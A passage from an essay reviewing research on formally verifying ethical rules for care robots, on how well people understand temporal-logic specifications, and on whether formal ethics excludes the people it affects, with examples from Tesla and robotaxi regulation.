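R3 requires the call by minute 4, so the design fails. A tester might easily have missed this, because every fall in the tests could have happened while the robot was idle. A model checker considers every sequence of events the model allows. The engineers can also see from the trace that they need to let the robot abandon the pasta straight away.

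Sometimes people change the requirement instead. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked a robot that helps someone dress and also watches for falls. One rule gave the robot one minute to call support if the user fell and agreed to a call. Another gave the user two minutes to agree to try again after the robot abandoned an attempt at dressing, and in the formal semantics the robot could not call support while it waited. If the user fell just as the dressing went wrong, the robot could not meet the one-minute deadline. A domain expert judged that deadline too strict, and the remedy was to relax it.

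This has the same weakness as shortening the ban in R3. Someone who has fallen and wants help may now wait longer because she was putting on a coat. Letting a fall interrupt the two minutes would have been better. The checker shows that the rules have to change, but not which change would harm the user least.

### What the tools have found

Feng and colleagues ran the largest test. Eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including the care robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that directs patients through emergency-department triage. They reviewed the rules by hand, and then LEGOS-SLEEC checked them in less than a minute per system.

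| Fault | Genuine cases |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflicts | 0 |
| Situational conflicts | 20 |
| Redundancies | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the article's abstract gives 62. The tool also flagged six concerns about insufficiency that the group decided were not real problems. Most repairs added a rule (60%) or refined one (23%).

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the method, because the people who wrote the rules had already read and discussed them without noticing any of these conflicts. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 or more, so it was easy to miss. Three of the conflicts were in the care robot's 39 rules. The University of Toronto's published version of those rules shows one of the repairs, a new event called AskCallHelp. The 38 insufficiencies are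 harder to interpret, because the number depends on how many concerns people listed.

All eight people co-authored the article, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who had developed the tool. There was no comparison group, so we do not know how many faults a second careful reading would have revealed.

Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with five experts on two systems, a firefighting drone and the dressing robot. Their tool found 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies in 17 rules for the drone, and 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies in 21 rules for the robot. Many of these were minor. The robot's conflicts arose largely because experts had used different names for the same ability. The tool also slows down badly as the deadlines in the rules get longer. When the researchers multiplied all the deadlines by eight, the redundancy check on the full set of 21 rules had not finished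 after six hours.

### Ranking values instead of writing exceptions

Every repair so far has added an exception or changed a number. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, try to avoid exceptions by giving each ethical property a priority. Protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only rank the properties, so protecting life does not count twice as much as truthfulness. To compare two actions, a program starts at the highest priority and counts how many properties each action violates there. If the counts are equal, it moves down to the next priority. At the first priority where the counts differ, it prefers the action with fewer violations.

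In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying violates truthfulness. The actions differ at priority 100, so the program selects the lie, although nobody wrote a rule allowing lies that save a life. The program still records the lie as a violation, which such an exception would have hidden.

Some properties can be strict, as non-discrimination is in the example. The program rejects any action that violates a strict property if there is an alternative that does not, however the two compare on everything else. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports a tie so that a person can decide or add a property. This is better than silently picking the first option, which would make the choice look more certain than it is.

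If there is a fire, the care robot calls under this ranking, because not calling endangers a life and protecting life ranks above respecting the woman's refusal. Without a fire, the result depends on whether leaving her on the floor counts as endangering her life. If it does, the robot calls despite her refusal; otherwise it respects the refusal. The property covers "substantial danger", so someone still has to decide how much danger is substantial.

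Counting violations also loses information. An action that endangers five people and an action that endangers one each violate the property about life once, so if they are otherwise alike, the program reports a tie. A tie at least prompts a person to step in, but the program would not report that the mother and the daughter disagree about whether life should rank above autonomy, because the ranking is an input.

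Drechsler and Plump want these comparisons to guide the training of AI systems from the start. The program could label examples for a model to learn from, for instance, and ties could show where the training needs more cases. They have written the program that compares actions but only outline the training. They also sketch how to add deadlines and sequences, which the care robot would need to wait ten minutes and ask again.

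### What a proof establishes

A successful verification proves that the model meets the specification. Drechsler and Plump state that this guarantee holds only relative to the chosen specification and the model of the world.

A design can be proved to satisfy a specification that is itself wrong. One of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules for the dressing robot requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". They explain that the robot needs the user's assent if there is no emergency. But when the conditions of several defeaters ("unless" clauses) are true, the last of them decides what the rule requires. In an emergency, that is "unless emergency", which specifies no response, so the rule requires nothing, even if the user is begging for help. The intended rule would have a single defeater, which applies when the user does not assent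 and there is no emergency. The tool correctly confirmed that the design satisfied the rule as written, but this was of little use because the rule was wrong. Experts in law and ethics had helped with these rules, but the mistake is easy to make because the rule seems to mean what they intended when it is read as ordinary English.

The proof also assumes that the sensors are reliable. In the SLEEC language, a measure always has a value, and the robot can read it immediately. A real robot has to ask the woman a question, wait, and interpret an answer such as "oh, don't fuss". If it records this as assent, it can follow R3′ perfectly and do the opposite of what she wanted. If she has fallen but is sitting up, HumanOnFloor may never occur, and then R3′ never applies.

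A machine can also behave differently from its verified model. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, a tutorial on the method by Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026), describes the final step as verifying software design models. Engineers can generate code automatically from a verified RoboChart model, which removes one source of error, but the code still depends on an unverified speech recogniser.

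Finally, the checker may have bugs. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that translating SLEEC rules for a different solver revealed errors in the existing translation into logic that could lead to wrong answers. Both programs needed several rounds of fixes. This is a good reason to check important rules with two independent tools.

Verification is still useful because it settles one question thoroughly and leaves people free to focus on the others. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives the rules a precise logical form, rightly concludes in its ethical statement that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

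### Giving up

Calinescu and colleagues allow the process to end with no robot. The people involved may be unable to agree on the rules, the robot may need an ability that nobody can build or afford, or it may no longer be useful once the engineers remove the abilities that caused moral problems. They count cancellation for any of these reasons as a positive outcome, because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of their homes.

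Writing this into the process is sensible, since engineers who find a fault will usually try to repair it. But it is hard to say when a team should stop. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria among the problems that still need work, and a company that has already paid for two years of development will be tempted to call a disagreement resolved. Feng and colleagues do not report cancelling any of their nine systems.

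The designer could also leave out one of the robot's functions. If the mother and the daughter cannot agree on what it should do after a refusal, it could still help with the pasta and call the fire brigade. But it would be strange for a robot to detect a fall and then do nothing, so the designer might have to remove the fall detector as well. The woman could instead wear a pendant with an alarm button, which would let her decide when to call but would be no help if she were unconscious.

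## Testing whether untrained readers understand the rules

Experts in law and ethics helped to write the dressing robot's rules in restricted English, and one of those rules still excused the robot from calling for help in an emergency. A woman who lives with a care robot, her daughter and the visiting nurse will have had far less practice with such rules. Yet engineers often recommend formal rules over neural networks because people can supposedly read them. Each symbol in a formal rule stands for something, such as a fall or a phone call, whereas a neural network contains millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Few researchers have checked whether people can read a rule and tell what the machine will do.

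### Capture the flag

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann 2023) reports the first experiment of this kind to include people without training in formal methods. The initials stand for signal temporal logic, a temporal logic that can also express measurements and exact time intervals. Sixty-two adults took part, most of them from a pool of volunteers at MIT, and 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

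The participants learned the notation and a simple game on a grid, and practised with feedback. In the game, a blue player has to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant then saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that limited what blue could do, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan that obeys it.
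- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

On average they got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

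Participants tended to err by approving specifications they should have rejected. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more often than not about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who read the care robot's rules this way would picture the woman falling, agreeing to a call and getting one, and would approve the rules without considering what happens if she is unconscious.

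Translating the symbols into English did not measurably improve participants' understanding, although they preferred the English version. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but unfamiliar symbols clearly weren't the only problem. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A designer therefore cannot find out whether people understand a rule by asking them, especially if they are colleagues who know formal methods.

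Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 that claimed people could understand the specifications. Three cited research on how people understand things, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

These results count against the general claim that formal rules are readable, but they do not show how well people would understand a care robot's rules. The task was an unfamiliar game with an objectively right answer. The woman knows her kitchen and her daughter, which may help her think of cases a stranger would miss. She may also assume the robot shares her common sense, which would make a gap in its rules harder to see.

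Having people draw routes before answering did not solve the problem either. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, gave 55 people ten specifications each in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. They spent about twice as long as people who only read the specifications and averaged 66% correct, or 67% if the software told them whether their routes obeyed the specification, compared with 62% for the readers. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages leave out eight people who gave up.

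One participant found a better method by imagining that the robot wanted to lose and checking whether the specification would stop it. Lawyers and auditors do something similar when they look for loopholes. Both research teams suggest that such people might be better than logicians at checking rules, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Readers with training

Training helps, but trained readers also make mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe 1990s experiments in which Rick Vinter and others tested computer scientists who knew Z, a notation for specifying software. They often used the shortcuts of everyday conversation instead of logic. For example, they treated a case as relevant because it contained the same words as the rule. They reasoned more loosely when the symbols referred to real things, which is worrying for a rule about something as real as a woman on the floor. Years of experience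 predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

Andreas Bollin and a colleague had more encouraging results with students on a specification course. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that a specification had left incomplete. They did worst at noticing what was missing, which is the skill a reader of the robot's rules mainly needs.

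Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied mistakes in linear temporal logic, which deals with the order of events but not their timing in minutes. The study began after two of them heard a roboticist make an error while introducing the logic in a research talk, and nobody in the audience noticed. They tested students taking a logic course over three years and 29 researchers who had encountered the logic before.

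| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when turning a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong when turning English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the designer writes

fallen → F call,

where F means "eventually". This looks like "if she falls, the robot calls", but it applies only to the first moment of the robot's operation. If she is standing when someone switches the robot on, the formula never requires a call. The designer needs G(fallen → F call), where G means "always".

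People also misread "until". In this logic, "the robot stays with her until help arrives" is true only if help does arrive. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought the robot could satisfy such a formula by staying forever. Ordinary English allows this reading, which suggests that replacing symbols with familiar words can hide a misunderstanding.

SLEEC rules might still do better than these logics, because they have few constructions and name events in recognisable words. Their developers describe them as accessible to lawyers and ethicists, but nobody seems to have tested whether people without relevant training understand them. The recognisable words also carry a risk, because readers may infer things from them that the checker does not. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman (2024) discuss a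 robot that must both mute notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. A reader can see that these clash, but a checker that treats the two names as arbitrary labels will not detect the conflict. They use a language model to suggest such connections, which people then review. The name "humanAssents" is likely to mislead the reader instead, because it suggests that a person has been asked and has answered, while the checker uses only a value that is false when she is unconscious.

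### Drawing the rule instead

If readers struggle with sentences, a picture might help. *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) presents a tool in which users choose from menus and see a graph of the behaviour they are asking for, such as a car's speed staying below a line for 40 seconds. The tool then writes the formula. After a 90-second tutorial, 20 students and 10 people from industry used the tool to translate ten English requirements about cars. Experts graded each formula from 1 to 5, and the students averaged 4.43 and the industry group 4.76.

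These scores are impressive after 90 seconds, but a formula scored 4 if it had an error that automatic debugging could fix, so 4.43 does not mean the formulas were nearly perfect. Most of the students were engineers, and there was no comparison group writing formulas by hand. The experiment tested whether students could write a rule, not whether they could judge somebody else's. They didn't spend longer on the steps they got wrong, which suggests they did not know they were making mistakes.

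The hardest task involved the difference between "and" and "if". "She falls and the robot calls" requires a fall, whereas "if she falls, the robot calls" does not. People would rarely confuse these in conversation, but in the tool they differed only in how the user connected two boxes.

### Getting people to read at all

Technical language can put people off before they reach the content. In 2020 Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 650 adults read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Those whose version contained jargon reported less interest in science and felt less qualified to discuss it. Defining the terms made no difference, so adding a glossary to the robot's manual may not help much.

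Equations can have the opposite effect, which may be worse. Kimmo Eriksson reported in 2012 that people with postgraduate degrees rated the summary of a research paper more highly when he had added a meaningless equation to it. Those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not, on average, rate it more highly. Neither experiment was about moral rules, but they suggest that a formula might make the woman's family stop reading, or assume that whoever wrote it must know best.

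### Translating the rule back

One remedy is to hide the formulas from users. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), Ye and Yin describe a system in which the user writes a requirement in ordinary language and a language model turns it into a formula. A separate step translates the formula back into ordinary language without access to the user's text, so that the original wording can't mask a mistake in the formula. The user accepts the result or explains what is wrong, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

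In one example, the user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula is translated back into English as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects that one instant is not enough, and the second formula is correct. The user would have needed to know the difference between the operators F ("at some point") and G ("at every point") to catch the error from the symbols alone.

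The main experiment used 500 requirements written by experts and had no human users. Language models took the user's role and accepted or rejected each formula. The four strongest translating models got between 81% and 89% right at the first attempt, and after feedback the automated judge accepted 98% or more. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong.

Ye and Yin then replaced the simulated user with real people, who supplied 40 requirements and tried each with seven models. The participants accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. Ye and Yin do not report how many people took part, whether they had technical backgrounds, or how many of the accepted formulas were correct. The last omission matters most because people readily approved bad specifications in capture the flag.

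Another of their experiments shows that errors by the automated judge can hide a drop in accuracy. When they made the judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, the acceptance rate for a mid-sized model rose to 92%, but the share of formulas that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%, because the system no longer corrected the mistakes that the judge accepted.

Readers could miss some faults even if the translation were perfect. The care robot's original rule for falls could be translated as "When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she has not agreed to a call. In that case, do not call for four minutes." This is accurate, and it sounds like what the designer wanted. Readers would notice the problem only if they thought of a person who cannot answer, and so cannot agree to a call.

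### Judging examples

People might find it easier to judge that case than to think of it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) have a program find the cases. It works roughly like this:

1. The user labels a few courses of events as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and provisionally adopts one of the shortest.
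3. It compares this formula with a rival and finds a course of events that one allows and the other forbids.
4. The user labels that too, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. It repeats the comparison until no remaining rival differs from the formula it has adopted.

Suppose two candidate rules for the care robot remain. One allows the robot not to call if the woman has not agreed to a call, and the other allows this only if she has said no. The rules differ when she falls and says nothing, and the robot does not call. The program would show the user this case, and almost anyone would label it unacceptable. That label would eliminate the first rule, and the user would not need to read either one.

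Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas. When it compared all the rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the right formula in every run. It needed about 16 labels on average when any sequence of events was possible, and between 12 and 13 in four simulated environments. The woman and her daughter could provide that many in an afternoon.

But the teacher in these experiments was also a program, which had the right formula and never mislabelled anything. A person might mislabel a case, and a single wrong label would make the learning program permanently discard the right rule. Users might also disagree. If the daughter calls a case unacceptable and her mother calls it acceptable, no formula fits both labels. If only the daughter labels the cases, the program will learn her rule. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work.

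The method is also limited to short rules. The largest formulas in the tests had seven parts, counting each operator and each basic statement. Even without its deadlines and its one-minute ban, the care robot's repaired rule has nine:

G((fallen & (assents ∨ ¬responsive)) → F call).

A search of all formulas with up to nine parts took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory, even with three basic statements instead of the four used here. Users can give hints to shorten the search, but when the program used a wrong hint to narrow it, the program found the right formula in as few as 58 of 100 runs.

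### Explaining a conflict

Ordinary readers also need help understanding what the checking software reports. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example of two conflicting rules about a fall. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes, and the other forbids a call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The software reports the conflict as a list containing the fall, the emergency level and a string of "tocks", which is of little use to a lawyer.

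Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, gives a language model this list, the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes a situation in which the rules conflict, explains why they conflict and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rules with deliberate faults. Each group had up to 25 minutes per task.

| Rules | Without the language model | With it |
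|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out | 4 of 4 fixed in 12.5 minutes |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out | 4 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes |

This is promising, but two groups are very few. Both groups used the language model in their first task but not in their second, so they may have been more tired when they worked without it. The participants were also professionals. The study counted a conflict as fixed once the checker stopped reporting it, so shortening the period in which the robot respects a refusal would have counted as a success, even though it was a poor solution to the clash between the refusal and the fire. Someone using the tool should therefore ask what each suggested repair would change in cases where there was no conflict.

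### A test for the care robot's rules

None of these remedies comes with evidence that the people who will live with a robot understand its rules, but the designer can collect some. She should recruit people like the future users, such as older people who live alone, their relatives and home carers, and leave out anyone who helped to write the rules. Half could read the rules in SLEEC's restricted English and half in a plain translation. Comparing how well the two groups understand the rules would show whether the translation helps.

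In the first part, they predict what the robot will do. Each person reads the original rule for falls and its repaired version, in random order and without being told which is which. A short note explains that the robot records her answer once, when it applies the rule. For each case, the reader decides whether the robot must call, must not call or may do either. None of the cases involves a fire, and no other rule applies.

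| Case | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| She falls and does not respond to the robot. What about the next four minutes? | Must not call | Must call |
| She falls and agrees to a call. What about the next four minutes? | Must call | Must call |
| She refuses. What about two minutes later? | Must not call | May do either |
| She refuses, then changes her mind after ten seconds. What about 30 seconds after the refusal? | Must not call | Must not call |
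| She refuses and is still on the floor an hour later. | May do either | May do either |

Giving the same answer every time earns at most four points out of ten. With a pass mark of eight, someone guessing at random would pass about once in 300 attempts. The designer should also ask readers how sure they are of each answer, because a case that most readers confidently get wrong needs rewording before the others.

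In the second part, readers look for faults in the rules. The designer tells them that some of the rules in this part are faulty, but not how many, and asks them to imagine a robot that obeys each rule while being as unhelpful as possible.

| Rule | A case that reveals the fault |
|---|---|
| When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes. | None intended |
| When someone is on the floor, call within four minutes, unless she has not agreed to a call. | She is unconscious |
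| When someone is on the floor and agrees to a call, call within four minutes. | None intended |
| When someone refuses help, wait until she asks for it. | She refuses and then passes out |
| When someone is on the floor and does not answer, call within four minutes. | None intended |
| When someone is on the floor and does not answer, finish the current task and then call. | The robot is halfway through cooking pasta |

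A reader earns a point for accepting a sound rule or for describing a case in which a faulty rule goes wrong. With three rules of each kind, accepting everything earns three points out of six, and rejecting everything without giving a reason earns none. The designer should report scores for sound and faulty rules separately, because an average could hide that readers accepted every faulty rule.

Some people will understand a rule that the designer thought was sound and still reject it. The woman might say that she often lies on the floor to stretch her back with her hearing aid out, and does not want an ambulance every time. The designer should record this as an objection, not a mistake. Whether she can get the rule changed is a matter of fair participation, which comprehension scores don't measure.

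## Judging whether those affected could take part

Suppose the woman who stretches her back on the floor understands the rule for silent falls and wants the manufacturer to change it. She tells the visiting nurse, who emails the company. The company replies that a panel of experts approved the rule and that a model checker verified the robot's design against it. Both statements may be true, but neither answers her objection, and she does not know how to take it further.

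In *On formal ethics versus inclusive moral deliberation*, Herzog (2021) argues that formalising ethics makes this kind of exclusion more likely. He uses "formal ethics" broadly, to cover rules that programmers write in advance, programs that learn moral judgements from data, and Gensler's formal ethics.

1. For a society to make moral progress, many of its members must understand why things are right or wrong.
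2. People gain this understanding largely by taking part in moral discussion, so the discussion has to be open to everyone on fair terms.
3. Formal ethics shuts out people who cannot handle the formalism and people who have no say in how others use it.
4. It also strengthens organisations that are already powerful, because they own the machines and decide what goes into them.
5. So formal ethics does not in itself support moral progress, and it may hold progress back.

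Someone who doubts this account of moral progress can still worry about exclusion. The woman has a claim to a say in what a machine does in her kitchen, whether or not her participation improves anyone's morals.

### Five conditions for a fair discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion in which "nothing coerces anyone except the force of the better argument". Herzog takes five conditions from him and argues that formalisation tends to breach each one.

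| Condition | How formalisation is supposed to breach it | How this might look with the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected takes part | Taking part requires technical skill | Nobody invites the daughter to a meeting about rules she cannot read |
| All have an equal chance to contribute | Experts' authority counts for more than other people's arguments | The woman drops her objection because a professor approved the rule |
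| Participants can empathise with each other | Formal ethicists treat emotion as a source of error | No fact in the robot's model records that she is afraid of hospitals |
| Differences in power are neutralised | A company controls both the machine and its code | The manufacturer changes the waiting time overnight |
| People deal with each other openly | The company treats the details as a trade secret | The family asks why the robot called and gets no answer |

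Real discussions never meet all five conditions, and critics have called Habermas naive. Herzog turns to the French philosopher Michel Foucault for a more realistic account of power. Foucault thought power is present wherever one person wants to direct what another does, so no discussion is free of it. Moral codes are one way of exercising power, since whoever settles what is right also settles how other people should behave. The daughter has power over her mother because she does the shopping and may one day choose the care home, and giving everyone equal time to speak would not remove that power.

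Herzog therefore keeps Habermas's conditions as a target. He accepts that some power is necessary, such as police power to enforce laws, and objects mainly to power that lets someone skip the debate. He also applies the conditions beyond formal meetings. People work out their moral views through many conversations and by acting on them, and they must be able to reopen a settled question when circumstances change. He doubts that free speech is enough to secure this, because money buys influence. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a company that obtained US citizens' Facebook data without authorisation and promised to influence voters with advertisements matched to their personalities. Its clients were paying to gain votes without having to debate, though it is doubtful how well the method worked.

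Formal methods require skill in symbols and mathematics, which takes time to learn and has little to do with ethics. People also tend to defer to anyone with apparent moral standing, so an expert who wants a fair discussion has to argue modestly and in words others understand. Herzog thinks a formula can obscure the argument it is meant to express. He cites Kyle Bogosian, who applied his own method of averaging over moral theories to a case and concluded that the procedure, "however ad hoc", seemed the best way to approach it. A designer who tells the family that waiting scored 6.60 obscures the argument in much the same way.

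Herzog quotes Gensler's warning that strong emotions can make us inconsistent and the Andersons' remark that people get "carried away". Fear and anger distort judgement, but someone who feels nothing at the thought of an old woman alone on the floor has probably missed something about her situation. Herzog adds that automation usually aims to save time, and often does so by cutting the time people spend trying to see a situation from someone else's position.

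This is the weakest of the five charges, because people can still spend time with the woman before they write a rule in logic. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) consider empathy important in the people who design a robot, though they do not expect to build it into the robot itself.

### Self-driving cars in 2021

Herzog's main example of corporate control and secrecy is Tesla. In 2016 the company announced that all its new cars would have the hardware needed for autonomous driving. As far as Herzog could tell, no national agency had yet published ethical guidelines on the subject. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, argued that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay releasing Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, for fear of bad press or legal liability. Herzog sees this as a simple utilitarian calculation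 that one company made on everyone's behalf.

By 2021, Tesla could change the behaviour of more than a million cars almost at once by sending them new software, and it kept the details of that software secret. People who disagreed could buy another car or vote for stricter laws, but only after Tesla had acted. Pedestrians who had never wanted a Tesla could not object by buying a different car.

Herzog did not deny that self-driving cars might save many lives, but he objected to using an unproven prediction of fewer accidents to justify settling the moral questions without consulting others. Even if accidents fell overall, some road users might face a greater risk than before without having been asked.

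### Public scrutiny in 2026

The prediction now has much more support, at least for robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports that the data continue to suggest that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, claims over 90% fewer collisions. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, call this a real achievement in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, but they point out that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. A crash rate also cannot show whether the people exposed to the remaining risk had any say in it.

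Scrutiny has improved much less than safety. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an audit of the data Tesla relied on when it certified that the cars met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information.

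Crash records have similar gaps. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and more redacted federal records. The system being on does not show that it caused a crash, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did.

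The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in April 2026 and has since urged the rest of the EU to adopt it. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that European regulators have kept the system's safety data secret under pressure from the company.

Outsiders do have some power. In September 2026 somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, and sent links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, but the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. So a member of the public can get a regulator to look at a car's behaviour before a child is hurt, which is more than Herzog's account suggests. But the petitioner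 could see only what the cars did, not whether a car missed the sign, misread it or followed a deliberate setting. The videos also came too late for parents to help choose any such setting.

### One choice in thousands of machines

Herzog also borrows a point from Johannes Himmelreich's work on cars approaching pedestrian crossings. If one driver edges past people waiting to cross, a few pedestrians suffer, but if a company programs a million cars to do the same, the behavior becomes a pattern of traffic, though individual passengers may not notice it.

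Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 care robots, each robot is refused four times a year, and all of them are set to wait ten minutes after a refusal before doing anything else. If waiting causes one extra death in every 10,000 refusals, the setting causes four deaths a year. Each family knows only that an old person refused help and died, and nobody can see the pattern without records from all the robots. The setting may still be right, since calling for help at once would override 40,000 refusals. But it is a policy for everyone the robots look after, unlike a nurse's decision to wait ten minutes with one patient.

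The robots also share the same limitations. If the speech recogniser cannot understand slurred speech, every robot may treat a user who has had a stroke as unresponsive. But the manufacturer can correct the mistake in all 10,000 robots overnight, while retraining 10,000 carers would take years. A learned program is as easy to copy as a written rule, so this problem comes from mass production, not from formal ethics. Because one mistake can affect every robot, a rule for 10,000 kitchens needs wider discussion than a rule for one.

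### Would ordinary discussion be fairer?

Ordinary language also excludes some people. Herzog accepts that moral discussion requires a good command of the language used, and that people educated in the humanities have an advantage. He replies that neither logic nor philosophy should be required for taking part, and that experts should translate their results into accessible language. This is reasonable, but it concerns how experts behave, and logicians can do it as well as philosophers.

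Formalism adds a barrier, since almost anyone can say "don't ring my daughter" but very few people can write it in temporal logic. For some people, though, a structured format removes a barrier. A woman who can no longer follow fast conversation after a stroke may find it easier to judge six short cases by pressing one of two buttons than to join a discussion with her daughter, a lawyer and a philosopher.

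Removing the formulas does not make a discussion equal either. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 workshops on moral imagination held for teams at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Nobody had to learn a formal language. Each team considered a story about a possible future for its product, played users, regulators and others, discussed the values at stake and drew up commitments.

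Existing hierarchies often carried over into the discussion. In one workshop, a senior manager used ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. The junior engineers said very little. The facilitators then had people write down their answers before speaking, and invited the juniors by name to contribute. By the afternoon, the juniors were challenging what the manager had said. In other workshops, however, calling on quiet people produced only short, reluctant replies.

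Some of the findings support Herzog. Words like "deontology" alienated engineers, and the facilitators moved to plain language. The evidence is limited because the researchers worked for Google, had a stake in the workshops' success, saw only teams that had volunteered and did not formally measure outcomes. They call their findings hypotheses. Engineers also played the parts of users and affected communities, which matters even more for judging participation, because a discussion can become more equal among the people in the room without including those the product will affect.

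Formal notation can help the weaker side in an argument. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012), argues that working with symbols while ignoring what they mean counteracts our tendency to let existing beliefs guide our reasoning. Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured this tendency in a 1983 experiment, in which people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

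Suppose the daughter says: "If Mum were confused, she would refuse help. She is refusing help. So she's confused." This may sound convincing to someone who already thinks her mother is confused. In symbols, it becomes

*c* → *r*, *r*, therefore *c*.

The argument has the same form as "If it's a cat, it has four legs. It has four legs. So it's a cat", which fails because the animal could be a dog. Writing the argument in notation shows that the person with more power in the family argued badly.

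This is a real benefit, but the cat probably persuades the family more than the symbols do. Someone who knows logic can find the flaw and then explain it in plain words. But if only the daughter's husband knows logic, the family may start to treat him as the judge of every argument. The notation also tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether refusing help is a sign of confusion.

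### Secrecy and ownership

A written rule gives people something definite to dispute. Anyone who reads the care robot's original rule for falls can work out that the robot must not call for help for an unconscious woman during the first four minutes. If the robot had learned the same behaviour from examples, people would have discovered it only by testing that case or when a woman passed out in front of the robot. This is a serious problem for Herzog's argument, which puts written rules and learned judgements in one category even though they can differ greatly in how easy they are to inspect.

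But people can criticise this rule only because Calinescu and colleagues published it. A manufacturer can keep a formal rule secret, just as it can a neural network. Even published rules may get little useful scrutiny, because untrained readers often approve faulty ones.

Two hypothetical care robots can help separate the effects of formalism from those of ownership. A local council owns one, publishes its formal rules and reviews them with residents every year. A company owns the other, which learned its behaviour from confidential recordings. The council's robot uses more formal logic and does better on nearly all of Habermas's conditions.

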